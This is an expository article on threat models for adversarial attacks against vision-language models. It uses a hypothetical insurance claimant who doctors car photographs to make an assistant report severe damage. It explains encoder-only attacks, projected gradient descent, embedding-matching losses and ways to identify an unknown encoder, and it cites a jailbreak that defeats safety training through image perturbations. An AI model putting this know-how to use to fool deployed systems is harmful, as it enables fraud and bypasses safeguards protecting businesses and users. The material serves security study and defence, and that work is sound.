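# Threat models for multimodal AI: how access to one component can expose the whole system

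## How an image reaches the language model, and what a threat model states

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and replies in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read scanned forms and describe scenes to blind users. In most of them, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small projector converts those numbers into inputs that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the reply. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the systems in much the same way.

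The parts often come from different sources. A developer can attach a public encoder to a private language model, so outsiders have full knowledge of the encoder but know almost nothing about the rest of the system. To study whether that knowledge is enough to make the whole system misread an image, security researchers use a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

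In a hypothetical case, an insurer asks customers to upload photographs of damaged cars. An assistant examines each photograph and reports what is damaged and how badly. A payment system settles small claims based on that report, and claims staff check a sample. The insurer uses an off-the-shelf public encoder, but it trained the projector and language model itself and keeps both private, along with the instructions. A claimant controls only the photograph.

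### From photograph to reply

Call the uploaded photograph x. The system resizes it (r), encodes it (E) and projects the result (P), and the language model (G) combines what arrives with the text of the instructions (t):

answer = G( P( E( r(x) ) ), t )

LLaVA-1.5 is a good example because it is fully open and attack researchers use it often. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from two public models, the encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

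The system first resizes the image. LLaVA-1.5 uses images of 336 by 336 pixels, which at three colour values per pixel makes 338,688 numbers. A phone photograph 4,032 pixels wide shrinks twelvefold in each direction, so each remaining pixel replaces about 144 original ones. A small detail, such as a hairline crack in a windscreen, may disappear before any neural network processes the image. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists unreadable text and vanishing small objects among the effects of resizing every picture to 896 by 896 pixels. Google added an optional routine that cuts pictures that resize poorly into crops and encodes each crop separately.

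The encoder then cuts the resized image into 576 squares, 24 to a side, each measuring 14 by 14 pixels. It passes them through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Each layer combines information across squares, so the numbers for a headlight come to depend on the bumper beneath it. The output is one patch token per square, or 576 tokens of 1,024 numbers each (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). These numbers carry information about shapes, materials and objects, whereas the input numbers recorded brightness. The encoder does not compress the image, since it outputs 589,824 numbers from an input of 338,688. CLIP also produces a class token that summarizes the whole image, but vision-language models typically use the patch tokens (Mei, Wang and colleagues, *VEAttack*, 2025).

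The projector is small by comparison. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix. The projector in LLaVA-1.5 has two layers. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it turns each patch token into 5,120 numbers, as many as the language model uses to represent a word. The 576 resulting vectors are the only information G receives from the photograph. They join the text tokens in one sequence, from which G generates its reply one token at a time.

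Other systems differ more in image size and token count than in overall design. Gemma 3 cuts its larger image into 4,096 squares and averages them down to 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Gemma 4 limits each image to a maximum of between 70 and 1,120 tokens, and the family's 12-billion-parameter model has no separate encoder (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

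### Why so many systems share an encoder

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, made CLIP by training two networks side by side, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs. The image network produces one embedding (a list of numbers standing for the whole input) per picture, the text network one per caption, and the procedure scores all N × N combinations by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If s(i, j) is the score of picture i with caption j, the loss for picture i is

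−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the comparison separates near misses. The loss is small only when the true caption outscores every other caption in the batch. A mirror-image loss makes each caption pick out its picture. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, N = 32,768, every step sets 32,768 true pairs against roughly 1.07 billion false ones.

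Pictures and sentences share one embedding space. A photograph of a dented door should lie closer to the words "a photo of a dented car door" than to "a photo of a kitchen", so anyone can sort pictures into categories by writing a sentence for each category and choosing the one nearest to each picture. With this method, CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The matching task used to train CLIP scores only the summary embedding, which in this family of encoders comes from the class token. The patch tokens that a vision-language model later reads are trained indirectly, because the class token draws on them.

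Training of this kind takes a lot of computation. The largest transformer version of CLIP took 12 days on 256 V100 processors, or about 3,000 processor-days. Liu and colleagues started with an encoder and a language model that were already trained, and needed about 26 hours on eight A100s: 6 hours to align image features with the language model on 558,000 image-text pairs, then 20 hours of training on following instructions about images. That is under nine processor-days, hundreds of times fewer than CLIP, though part of the difference is due to the A100 being a faster chip.

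Reusing a pretrained encoder improves quality as well as saving time. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained the same small language model twice, once with SigLIP 2, a newer public encoder from Google, and once with bare pixels fed through a single linear layer. Seeing the image raised accuracy on the digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two or three points without it. A copy of the encoder that started from random weights did not close this gap over its first 8 billion training tokens, so the benefit comes from the pretrained weights rather than the design. These were small models early in training, and Ge and colleagues found that large production models without an encoder do learn to use the layout of a page. Still, a firm that wants an assistant to read number plates this year has good reason to download a pretrained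 encoder.

Developers often freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train everything else. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that this has essentially no effect on quality. Freezing saves memory. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small model for cybersecurity images, it halved the memory needed for intermediate results. Google used the same frozen 400-million-parameter encoder in the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

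A frozen encoder may still differ from the public download. The Gemma 3 encoder is a variant of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, and Google fine-tuned it on visual-assistant data. Other developers do not freeze the encoder. InternVL3, an open model that *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) compares with Gemma 3, has an encoder that was adapted to its language model through joint training. An attacker who downloads the public version therefore has an exact copy in some cases and a closely related version in others, and cannot tell which from the encoder's name alone.

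### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model respond wrongly. The alteration needs a limit, since otherwise the attacker could swap in a different photograph. The usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255 therefore allows a change of up to four steps in either direction on the original scale, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 124 to 132.

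Random changes of that size usually do little, but an attacker can set many values together, and that makes small changes dangerous. With 338,688 colour values and about nine choices for each, the number of possible alterations has more than 300,000 digits, so blind search is hopeless. An attacker can use a gradient instead. Given a measure L of how wrong the model's output is, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise L, for all the values at once. Computing it directly means working backwards from L to the pixels, which requires the weights of every network in between.

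Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard way of using this information. Move every value a small step α in the direction that raises L, pull back any value that has left the budget, and repeat:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

Here sign keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. Mei and colleagues, for instance, run 100 steps of 1/255 within budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. A value can reach the edge of the larger budget in four steps. The other 96 are included because the right direction for one pixel changes as its neighbours change, so many values have to reverse direction.

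Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure 100,000 times from random points inside the budget, on classifiers for small images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is some reason to trust a thorough run, but not a short one that fails. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025) points out that a strong attack may need thousands of steps to measure a model's resistance accurately.

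The choice of L determines whether an attack is untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so L measures the distance from the correct answer and the attacker tries to increase it. In a targeted attack, L measures the distance from a particular wrong answer, and the attacker tries to reduce it. Which attack is useful depends on the attacker's goal. If an insurer's assistant mistakes a dented door for a kitchen, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but the claimant gains nothing. The claimant needs the assistant to report "severe structural damage" when shown a scratched bumper. The kitchen error would be enough for someone who only wants to destroy the insurer's confidence in the product.

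### Goal, capability, knowledge

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of any defence because, they argue, a claim of security without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. A threat model has the three parts named at the outset, and each needs to be specified carefully.

The attacker's goal includes both the kind of harm and how precise it is. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks on predictive systems by whether they interrupt a service, make it perform wrongly or extract private information. Causing a system to produce a false damage report is a targeted attack of the second kind.

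*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) defines knowledge as what the attacker has access to or knows about, and capability as what the attacker can alter. The literature disagrees on how to classify queries, the inputs an attacker can submit to observe the replies. Carlini and colleagues count them as a form of access under knowledge, while Vassilev and colleagues list them as a capability. The number of queries matters more than their classification, because an attacker with a million queries can observe far more replies than one with ten. Knowledge is commonly described as white-box (full knowledge of the target), black-box (little or none) or grey-box (anything in between).

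In the threat model for the insurance example, the claimant's goal is to get a report of severe damage from a photograph of light damage. The claimant can change each colour value of that photograph by up to 4/255 before upload, and can file perhaps two claims a year. The claimant has complete knowledge of r and E, which anyone can download, but none of P, G or t. This threat model still differs from most experiments, which apply the limit on colour changes to the small image that enters the encoder, whereas the claimant alters the large image that enters r. Changes that vary from pixel to pixel partly cancel when 144 pixels merge into one. Resizing is simple arithmetic, so a claimant who knows the routine can compute the gradient through it, but the threat model should list this extra knowledge.

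A fair objection is that real fraudsters do not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a US identity-verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. They also describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The makers of those examples had used cropping, masking and blurring. Carlini and colleagues accept much of this objection and call small-budget threat models "highly limited", but they argue that a model that fails under a tight budget will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions. The converse does not hold, since an assistant that withstands every change of 4/255 may still be fooled by a well-placed sticker. The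 tight budget also matters for the insurer because claims staff look at some of the photographs, so a doctored one has to look honest to them too.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a stated threat model and can't be compared directly across different threat models. For example, if one team uses the encoder's weights to make a system's captions wrong, and another makes a system output a chosen sentence without access to the weights, their success rates don't show which system is weaker.

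## White-box, grey-box and black-box access, component by component

Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge with a single term, either white-box, grey-box or black-box. This works reasonably well for one classifier, but in a vision-language model an attacker can know one component completely and the others not at all. None of the three terms describes that situation, though researchers have applied each of them to it.

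### The standard definitions

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose before training). Full knowledge also covers the defences. If the insurer blurs every photograph slightly before encoding it, an attacker who knows this and designs an alteration that survives blurring is carrying out an adaptive attack, which is white-box under the NIST definition. Few real attackers know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues say that white-box attacks are studied mainly to test a system and its defences against the worst case.

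A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit queries. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical, because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Grey-box access covers everything between black-box and white-box. The taxonomy's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, one who has the weights but not the training data, and one who knows the feature representation, the form the input takes once a system has extracted features from it. In the insurer's assistant, the encoder E extracts the features, so a claimant who has downloaded E knows the feature representation exactly and counts as grey-box.

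Read literally, the definitions also count someone as a grey-box attacker if they have copied every weight in the assistant but have never seen the training data. That person can compute the gradient of any answer with respect to any pixel. The claimant with a free download can't do this, although both count as grey-box attackers.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses a similar division, with notation that makes gaps in the attacker's knowledge easier to see. It represents that knowledge as four items: the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. A hat marks an item that the attacker has to approximate.

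- Perfect knowledge (white-box): (D, X, f, w)
- Limited knowledge (grey-box), in the typical case: (D̂, X, f, ŵ)
- Zero knowledge (black-box): (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

The typical limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or the trained parameters. The attacker collects data from a similar source, perhaps labels it with the target's decisions, and trains a substitute model. If the algorithm is secret as well, the attacker must also estimate it (written f̂ instead of f), and Biggio and Roli still call the attack grey-box.

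They argue that "zero" is an exaggeration, so each of the four entries in the last list has a hat instead of being left blank. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and can infer that an animal classifier was trained on pictures of animals. Attackers need some knowledge of this kind. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program will not fool a detector that only analyzes how programs behave when they run. Every claimant likewise knows that the insurer's assistant reads photographs of damaged cars.

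The notation has one slot for parameters, but the assistant has three sets of them, in E, P and G. Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker knows the whole target approximately, whereas the claimant knows E exactly and doesn't know P or G at all. Their framework can handle this case if it is applied to each component in turn, which is roughly what a component-level threat model does.

### What a black box gives back

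Two black-box attackers can have very different levels of access. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can submit queries before the final attempt, what each query returns, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and how much of that data the attacker has. They recorded the use of ready-made models separately, because an attacker who downloads a trained model benefits from its training data without holding any data.

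For classifiers, Suya and colleagues distinguish replies that contain only the winning label, scores for the top few labels, and scores for every label. Replies from a vision-language system, or from its encoder, vary more widely:

- **A full embedding.** A service that exposes the encoder returns all the numbers it computed for the image.
- **Scores.** The service returns the reply along with the probabilities that the language model gave to its words. Vassilev and colleagues note that services for generative models differ on this, and also on whether they offer several alternative replies.
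- **Text.** The attacker sees the reply and nothing else.
- **Nothing.** The attacker submits the image and never learns what the system made of it.

When a claimant changes a few pixels, the system's output determines how well they can tell whether the change helped. With the embedding, almost any change produces a measurable shift, and the claimant can check whether it went in the right direction. With scores, the probability of "severe" might rise from 0.011 to 0.012, a small but usable difference. With text, the reply is "scratched bumper" both times, so the claimant learns only that the change was too small. A claimant who gets nothing back has to prepare the image elsewhere without knowing whether it will work. The insurer's actual claimants fall between the last two cases, because they see a payment or a refusal but not the damage report.

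The number of queries matters just as much. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can evade a classifier with typically under 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker limited to two claims a year would need 500 years to make 1,000 queries. Suya and colleagues describe a black-box attacker at the other extreme, who runs the model on their own computer inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the weights. This attacker can query the model all day and pays only for electricity.

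Suya and colleagues found that attackers do better when their own model's training data partly overlap with the target's than when there is no overlap. They suggest that the most realistic attacker may be one with plenty of data that only loosely resemble the target's. A claimant could easily be in that position, since the web has many photographs of dented cars. The researchers found no published attack that assumed this situation, and half of the 24 combinations in their classification were empty.

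One experiment complicates any ranking of attackers by access. It tested a new targeted attack for someone who sees the winning label and its score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The attack beat the best earlier one designed for that situation, but it mostly lost to an existing attack that uses only the label. More information can't make an attacker weaker, since anyone who sees the score can ignore it, so the result shows that methods for using the score were still poor. A low success rate with more access may therefore mean only that few people have worked on the problem.

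### The same access under three names

The confusion is worst for the attacker at the centre of this subject, who has the encoder's weights and nothing else.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) calls access to the encoder white-box because the attacker can see everything inside it. The paper's white-box attack on FastVLM, one of the four systems it covers, uses only the encoder, which has 125 million of the system's 7.8 billion parameters (1.6%).

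Mei and colleagues call the same access grey-box. Their attacker has the image and the encoder's weights, but not the weights of the projector or the language model, and not the question that accompanies the image. *PA-Attack* (2026), which describes another attack on the encoder alone, also uses this label, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives access to the vision encoder as an example of grey-box knowledge.

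*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes its setting as black-box because the attacker has no access to the language model. It shows that images made with access to the vision encoder alone can defeat the safety training of several vision-language models.

Each label is defensible. Zini and colleagues label access to the component under attack, *Jailbreak in pieces* labels access to the component that misbehaves as a result, and Mei and colleagues label access to the whole system. Sorting the literature by label therefore puts the same attacker in three different categories.

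The same label can also cover different attackers. Some attacks use a substitute encoder, a public model that takes the place of one the attacker doesn't have. Mei and colleagues classify these attacks as black-box, while *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) and *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) classify them as grey-box. The 2025 survey does so because the attacker uses partial knowledge of the target's structure, such as the type of encoder it contains. Its grey-box section includes an attack on Google's chatbot Bard, though the same passage describes Bard as a black-box model. A "grey-box attack" may thus require the target's exact encoder, or only one that somewhat resembles it.

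*PA-Attack* compares a black-box method that uses a perturbation budget of 16/255 with grey-box methods that use 2/255. The paper states both budgets, but a reader who remembers only the labels will attribute the whole difference in results to what the attacker knew, even though the black-box attacker could also change each pixel by up to eight times as much.

Complaints that "black-box" is used inconsistently predate vision-language models. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, pointed out that the "black-box" attacker in one well-known paper knew all the features the target used, while the "black-box" attacker in another had only the raw data. They added that commercial products rarely fit either extreme. A malware detector might have a published architecture but private training data, and might combine public features with secret ones.

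### A table for the insurer's assistant

A component-level threat model specifies the attacker's access to each part of the system separately. The table below lists this access for four people who want the assistant to report severe damage. All four are bound by the original claimant's limits on changes to the photograph and on claims, and differ only in what they know.

The first attacker is a former engineer who left the insurer with a copy of every weight. The second is the claimant from the earlier example, who has downloaded the public encoder. For the other two, suppose the insurer's encoder is private, since an attacker who could download it would not need a substitute. The third attacker can use an embedding endpoint, a service that accepts an image and returns its embedding, perhaps because the insurer also runs a photo search on the same encoder. The fourth has only a public encoder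 that may or may not resemble the private one.

| Part of the assistant | All weights | Encoder's weights | Embedding endpoint | Substitute encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing (r) | Known | Known | Happens inside the service | Guessed |
| Encoder (E) | Weights | Weights | Queries only, one embedding per image | None, but has a similar model |
| Projector (P) | Weights | None | None | None |
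| Language model (G) | Weights | None | None | None |
| Instructions (t) | Known up to departure | None | None | None |
| Filters and staff checks | Known up to departure | None | None | None |

The entries determine how each attacker can define the measure L for a targeted attack, and whether its gradient is available.

The former engineer can define L on the reply itself:

L = −log p( "severe structural damage" | x, t )

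and work backwards through G, P, E and r to the pixels. The claimant with the encoder's weights can't compute that probability, and has to choose a goal that E can express. One option is to take a photograph x* of a wrecked car and make the scratched bumper look like it to the encoder:

L = d( E(r(x)), E(r(x*)) )

where d is the distance between the two outputs. The gradient is available, but the claimant is betting that P and G will turn a wreck-like encoding into the words "severe structural damage". The attacker with the endpoint can measure a similar distance for any image but can't compute the gradient, and has to estimate the right direction from repeated queries. The fourth attacker has a distance and a gradient, but both belong to the substitute encoder E′:

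L = d( E′(x), E′(x*) )

so the attack depends on transfer to E as well as on what P and G do afterwards.

The last three columns have identical entries from the projector down, and the three attackers differ almost entirely in the encoder row. A label for the whole system mostly describes the closed parts these columns have in common, so it does little to distinguish the attackers.

Even the access in the first column falls short of white-box access as NIST defines it, because the engineer may never have had the training data, and the insurer may have rewritten the instructions or added a filter since the engineer left. A stolen copy of last year's instructions may therefore be useless, though the encoder's weights still reveal a lot.

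The entry for the endpoint must also specify which output the service returns. A photo search needs only the class token, which summarizes the image, whereas the assistant uses the patch tokens. An attacker who changes the class token substantially has some reason to expect that the patch tokens changed too, but can't confirm this directly through the endpoint.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the insurer downloads a public encoder and continues training it on its own claim photographs, without releasing the result. The claimant has the original version, E₀, while the assistant runs the modified one, E₁. Although E₀ is public, the claimant belongs in the fourth column rather than the second, with an unusually good substitute, because they can compute gradients only for E₀. Suciu and colleagues explain that when a network learns its own features, an attacker with partial knowledge ends up with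 a different, approximate version of the internal representation, which affects the success rate. The size of the effect here depends on how far the extra training moved the encoder, which has to be measured. In the table, "has the original version of E" is a more useful entry than either "weights" or "none".

The claimant may not know which case applies, but an endpoint that returns embeddings would help to settle it. The claimant could submit one photograph, run the same photograph through the public download with the same resizing, and compare the two embeddings. If they match up to rounding, the insurer is almost certainly using the public weights unchanged, and a single query has moved the claimant to the second column. Access to the endpoint and access to the public download can therefore combine to give full knowledge of the encoder, even though each looks modest separately. Private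 fine-tuning also fails to keep the weights secret if the developer later publishes them, as Google did with the encoder in Gemma 3.

The other hard case is a closed product built on an open component. If the product contains an unmodified copy of CLIP, anyone can download the exact weights of the part that processes images, even if the vendor publishes no weights and offers only a web page, which most people would call black-box access. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* treats this mixture of open and proprietary parts as the reason that grey-box assumptions suit multimodal systems so well. Zini and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare images on an open model and use them against any system that relies on the same encoder.

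The attacker still has to find out which encoder the product uses, so "weights public, identity unknown" is a separate entry from "weights". This secrecy is fragile because the vendor is hiding only the encoder's name, which a licence notice or a talk by one of its engineers could reveal. The entry can then change overnight even though the product has not, so a component-level threat model should have a date on it.

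### Do the tables become unmanageable?

One objection to specifying access to each component is that it takes too much bookkeeping. An insurance assistant with six components and only four levels of access to each has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible threat models. Nobody will test them all, and most researchers would rather write "grey-box" and run the experiment.

A paper about one attack doesn't have to test every combination of component and access level, because it needs only one column of the table, and most of that column is usually empty. Suciu and colleagues kept their own scheme manageable with a short questionnaire covering four dimensions: the features the attacker knows, the algorithm, the training examples, and the features the attacker can change. For each dimension, they ask whether a paper states the attacker's limits and whether it tests the attack under them, and they answer "yes",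 "omitted" or "irrelevant". When they applied this to a well-known attack by Carlini and a co-author, the algorithm was a "yes" because the paper specifies full knowledge of the model. Training examples were "irrelevant" because the attack never uses them. Knowledge of the features was "omitted", which showed that the paper had left an assumption about it unstated.

The table stays small mainly because components an attack doesn't need are marked "irrelevant". The label also separates what the attack needed from what the researchers had, which are often confused. Zini and colleagues attacked open systems, so they had access to all the weights, but their method needed only the encoder and would work equally well for someone who had nothing else. The whole column for an attack like theirs fits in one sentence, about as long as the usual justification for calling it white-box: the attacker knows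 how inputs are resized, has the exact weights of the deployed encoder, and needs no queries or anything else.

The number of cases shrinks further because attackers can ignore access they don't need. Anyone with the encoder's weights can run the encoder, and so can do whatever an attacker with only the endpoint can do. A defence that stops every attack using the weights will therefore also stop every attack through the endpoint. If it has only survived one attack using the weights, it may still fail against an attacker with the endpoint, because attacks that use more information are sometimes less effective, as the experiment by Suya and colleagues suggests.

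The objection is stronger for larger systems. An assistant that also listens to phone calls, searches a database of repair prices and remembers earlier claims might need 15 rows. Its developers can group components with the same level of access, such as everything they trained themselves and never released. They should keep a separate row for anything they downloaded, because outsiders can download it too.

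## Why access to one component can be enough

The claimant who has downloaded the insurer's encoder knows nothing about the projector, the language model or the instructions. The argument that the download may be enough anyway has four premises:

1. Everything the language model learns about the photograph passes through the encoder.
2. The attacker can compute the encoder's output, or estimate it well.
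3. Some image within the perturbation budget has the embedding the attacker wants, or one very close to it, and the attacker can find that image.
4. The rest of the system treats nearly equal embeddings alike.

If all four conditions hold, the system can respond to a photograph of a scratched bumper as if it showed a wreck, regardless of what the private components contain.

### A three-pixel example

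Take an image with three pixels, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), and an encoder that outputs two numbers:

E(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃)

The images (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.4) differ in every pixel, but both have the embedding (0.7, 0.8). A language model that receives only the embedding can't distinguish them, however large or well trained it is. An attacker can be sure of this without knowing anything else about the model.

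The attacker can also move an embedding on purpose. Adding (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to the first image moves its embedding from (0.7, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.8). The two images above also differ by 0.1 in each pixel but have the same embedding, so whether a change of this size moves the embedding depends on its direction.

With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the attacker still can't reach some embeddings. Suppose the attacker wants (0.9, 0.6). The gap between the two embedding numbers equals x₁ − x₃, and it would have to change by 0.4. Moving each of these two pixels by up to 0.1 can change the gap by at most 0.2.

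The example is easier than a real attack partly because it maps three numbers to two, so some images must share an embedding. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 outputs more numbers than it takes in, so there is no such guarantee, and attackers on real systems try to approximate the target embedding rather than match it exactly.

### The 2018 attack on student networks

Wang, Yao and colleagues made much the same argument about image classifiers in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), five years before the first LLaVA. They studied transfer learning, in which a developer copies a public "teacher" network, replaces its last layer and trains this "student" on a smaller set of images. Developers often freeze most of the copied layers, which reduces the data they need. The attacker has the teacher's weights and knows which layers the developer froze, but doesn't have the student's weights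 or training data. The attacker sends the student only the finished attack image, without any test queries beforehand.

Each layer of such a network receives only what the layer before it passes on. If an altered image produces exactly the same numbers at the last frozen layer as some target image, the student must give both images the same label, regardless of what the later layers contain. An exact match is rarely possible with small changes, so the attacker gets as close as the budget allows:

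minimize ‖T(x′) − T(x\*)‖ subject to d(x′, x) < P

Here T is the teacher up to the last frozen layer, x is the original image, x′ the altered one and x\* the target. The function d scores visible distortion from 0 (identical) to 1, so the limit P can't be compared to a limit on how much each pixel may change. Altering one image took about two minutes on a single graphics card.

Wang and colleagues built four student models and attacked each with 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of source and target images. They kept the alterations too small for them to notice themselves.

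| Student's task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The untargeted result for irises means little, because almost any noise made that student misclassify images. The targeted success rates are more informative, and they fall steeply as the developer retrains more of the network. Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional attack, which made the teacher give a wrong label, but fewer than 0.3% of those images fooled the students. The attacker benefited from the internal representation that the student shared with the teacher, but not from the teacher's labels or decision boundaries.

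Wang and colleagues also found a way to identify an unknown teacher with a few queries. For each candidate, the attacker prepares an image that makes the teacher's last shared layer output zeros. If the student was copied from that teacher, its scores then depend only on the fixed offsets in its final layer and are unusually even. On a measure of unevenness from 0 to 1, the image for the right teacher gave at most about 0.06, and the image for every wrong one gave more than 0.44. They combined this method with the 2018 attack to fool students that they had trained by following the tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and PyTorch, with success rates of 96.5%, 99.4% and 88.0%. The method requires a student that returns scores and has only one new layer, so it would not work on the insurer's assistant without changes.

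Later attacks needed even less access. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that used only the victim's feature extractor, with no information about its labels, and cut the accuracy of a small image classifier by more than 40%. The attack in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* requires only the public pretrained model. Rezaei and Liu (2019) explain in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* that this attack needs no picture of the target class because a simple final layer adds up weighted features, so one very large feature value can trigger whichever class gives it the most weight.

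Those later layers were small and picked one label from a short list. The insurer's private component is a language model with billions of parameters that also reads instructions, so each premise needs testing again for such systems.

### Can the photograph reach the language model another way?

*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in LLaVA, the projector's output stays fixed while the language model writes its reply, so the language model cannot re-examine the image. It also cannot recover most of what the encoder discards. For example, *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (2026), a survey of systems that locate objects in images, notes that if the encoder discards too much local structure, the language model can't fully recover an object's precise boundaries by reasoning.

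The premise fails most obviously when the system has a second path from the image. Suppose the language model in the three-pixel example also receives x₂ directly. This value is 0.5 for one image and 0.4 for the other, so the model can distinguish them. Its inputs now determine all three pixels, so any two different images give it different inputs.

Real systems sometimes have such a path. Some of those in the survey leave the last step, drawing an object's outline, to SAM, a separate segmentation model that processes the picture itself. The insurer might run a text reader for number plates, or compare each upload with photographs from earlier claims. But a second path only helps if something downstream uses it to check the first. If the assistant's damage report still depends on the attacked encoder alone, a correct outline of the bumper won't change the word "severe" in the report. Extra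 crops, like the optional ones in Gemma 3, don't count as a second path because they all pass through the same encoder. They do require the attacker to fool that encoder on several overlapping views at once.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model is an exception of a different kind, since it gives outsiders no separate encoder to attack on its own.

### What if the insurer has changed the encoder?

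The second premise fails if private fine-tuning has made the attacker's calculations wrong, and the flower result of 1.1% suggests that it can.

By contrast, when Wang and colleagues retrained every layer of the PyTorch student, which tells ants from bees, in another experiment, the targeted attack still worked 87.4% of the time. They suggest that the retraining, 25 passes over the data at a low learning rate, had barely changed the weights. Part of the contrast with the flowers comes from the number of classes, however. When there are only two, any wrong answer is the targeted one, so the fairer comparison is with the untargeted result of 37.25% for flowers. The difference is still large, which fits their explanation.

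Other work also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning changes a model too little to protect it. Rezaei and Liu report that the feature extractor stays close to the teacher's even when a developer retrains the entire student. *Renofeation* (2020) found that an attack designed for students with a retrained last layer also fooled students that were fine-tuned from end to end. Networks trained from random weights resisted the attack much better, but they were often much less accurate, and few developers will accept that loss. Retraining more layers can also reduce accuracy when data is limited. When Wang and colleagues cut the face data from 90 images per person to 50, a student with only its last layer retrained reached 97.69% accuracy, while one with two more layers retrained reached only 19.1%.

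Fine-tuning an encoder to resist attacks can protect it against adversarial images made on the original version. Mei and colleagues used the original CLIP to make such images, then tested them on a LLaVA-1.5 system whose CLIP encoder other researchers had retrained to resist small perturbations. The system's captioning score fell only from 102.4 to 100.4, whereas the same attack ruined the captions of a system that used the original CLIP.

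### How close can a small change get?

The photograph of the wreck has exactly the wanted embedding, but it lies far outside the budget. The attack depends on whether some image within 4/255 of the photograph of the scratched bumper has an embedding close enough to the wreck's.

In the face experiment, the attack's success depended on which layer the attacker tried to match. Targeted success was at least 88.4% at layer 13 or deeper, but fell to 1.2% at layer 10 or shallower. Wang and colleagues explain that shallow layers represent lines and edges, which are hard to imitate with small changes. Deeper layers keep less of this detail, which leaves the attacker more freedom. A vision encoder is deep, which helps the attacker, but the language model reads hundreds of patch tokens. The attacker therefore has to match the encoder's output for every part of the picture, which is harder than matching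 a single summary.

Evidence from a current vision-language model is less encouraging for the attacker than the 2018 numbers. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with a budget of 16/255. The first stage used only the encoder and tried to pull each of 200 photographs towards the caption "A coconut." After 500 steps, 47 photographs had met the threshold for success. All 200 then went through a second stage, which used the whole model. After that stage, the model's own description included the word "coconut" for 38 of the 47.

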